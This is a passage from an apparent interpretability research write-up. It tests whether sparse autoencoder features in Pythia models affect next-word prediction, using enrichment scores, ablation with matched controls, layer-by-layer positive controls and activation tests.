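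For sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many features, the descriptive test did reject all 16 null features. The test measured enrichment, which is how many times more often a certain word comes next when the feature is active than it does overall. Features passed if they scored above 4. The null features were easy to reject because none scored above 1.2, while the real features that some of them imitated scored 137 to 187.

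The consequence test ablated each feature, removing its contribution from the activations. If a feature helps the model predict its word, ablating it should worsen predictions of that word more than predictions elsewhere. Of the 600 most enriched features, 405 had enough data and a suitable control. The predicted effect appeared for 45% of those 405, compared with 0.5% of matched controls, which were about equally active but associated with other words.

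Enrichment is therefore informative, but it leaves more than half of the accepted features without support. The 0.5% rate for controls comes from a majority verdict on three controls per feature, and using only the first control gives 2%. An earlier run, before several changes to the method, gave 46% for features and 7% for controls.

The unsupported 55% could be features with no specific effect on their word, or features whose effect the ablation did not detect. As a positive control, the researchers removed the direction in the activations that should most directly raise the score of the feature's word. The results varied greatly between layers.

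| Pythia model and layer | Enriched features supported | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M, layer 4 | 24% | 79% | 0% |
| 160M, layer 8 | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| 410M, layer 8 | 42% | 7% | 93% |
| 410M, layer 16 | 58% | 55% | 19% |

In layer 8 of the larger model, removing the direction usually harmed predictions of other words more than predictions of the chosen word. As with the first ARC leak, the intervention did not produce the effect the test was supposed to detect. The ablation test may well work in that layer, because it supported 42% of the real features. But no one knows how many real effects it misses there, so we can't conclude much about the 58% that failed it.

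In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of the positive controls and supported 40% of the enriched features. If it detects features' effects as reliably as the controls, about 44% of the features (0.40/0.90) have such an effect. The true share could be higher, because the controls were directions chosen for their influence on the word and are probably easier to detect. The 90% may also overstate the test's sensitivity, because the researchers used the same score to decide which layers had valid controls.

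When the researchers instead activated each feature where it was normally inactive, 65% of the 405 features helped the model predict their word, including 100 of the 222 that ablation had not supported. Some of these may be false alarms, because this second test had no matched controls.
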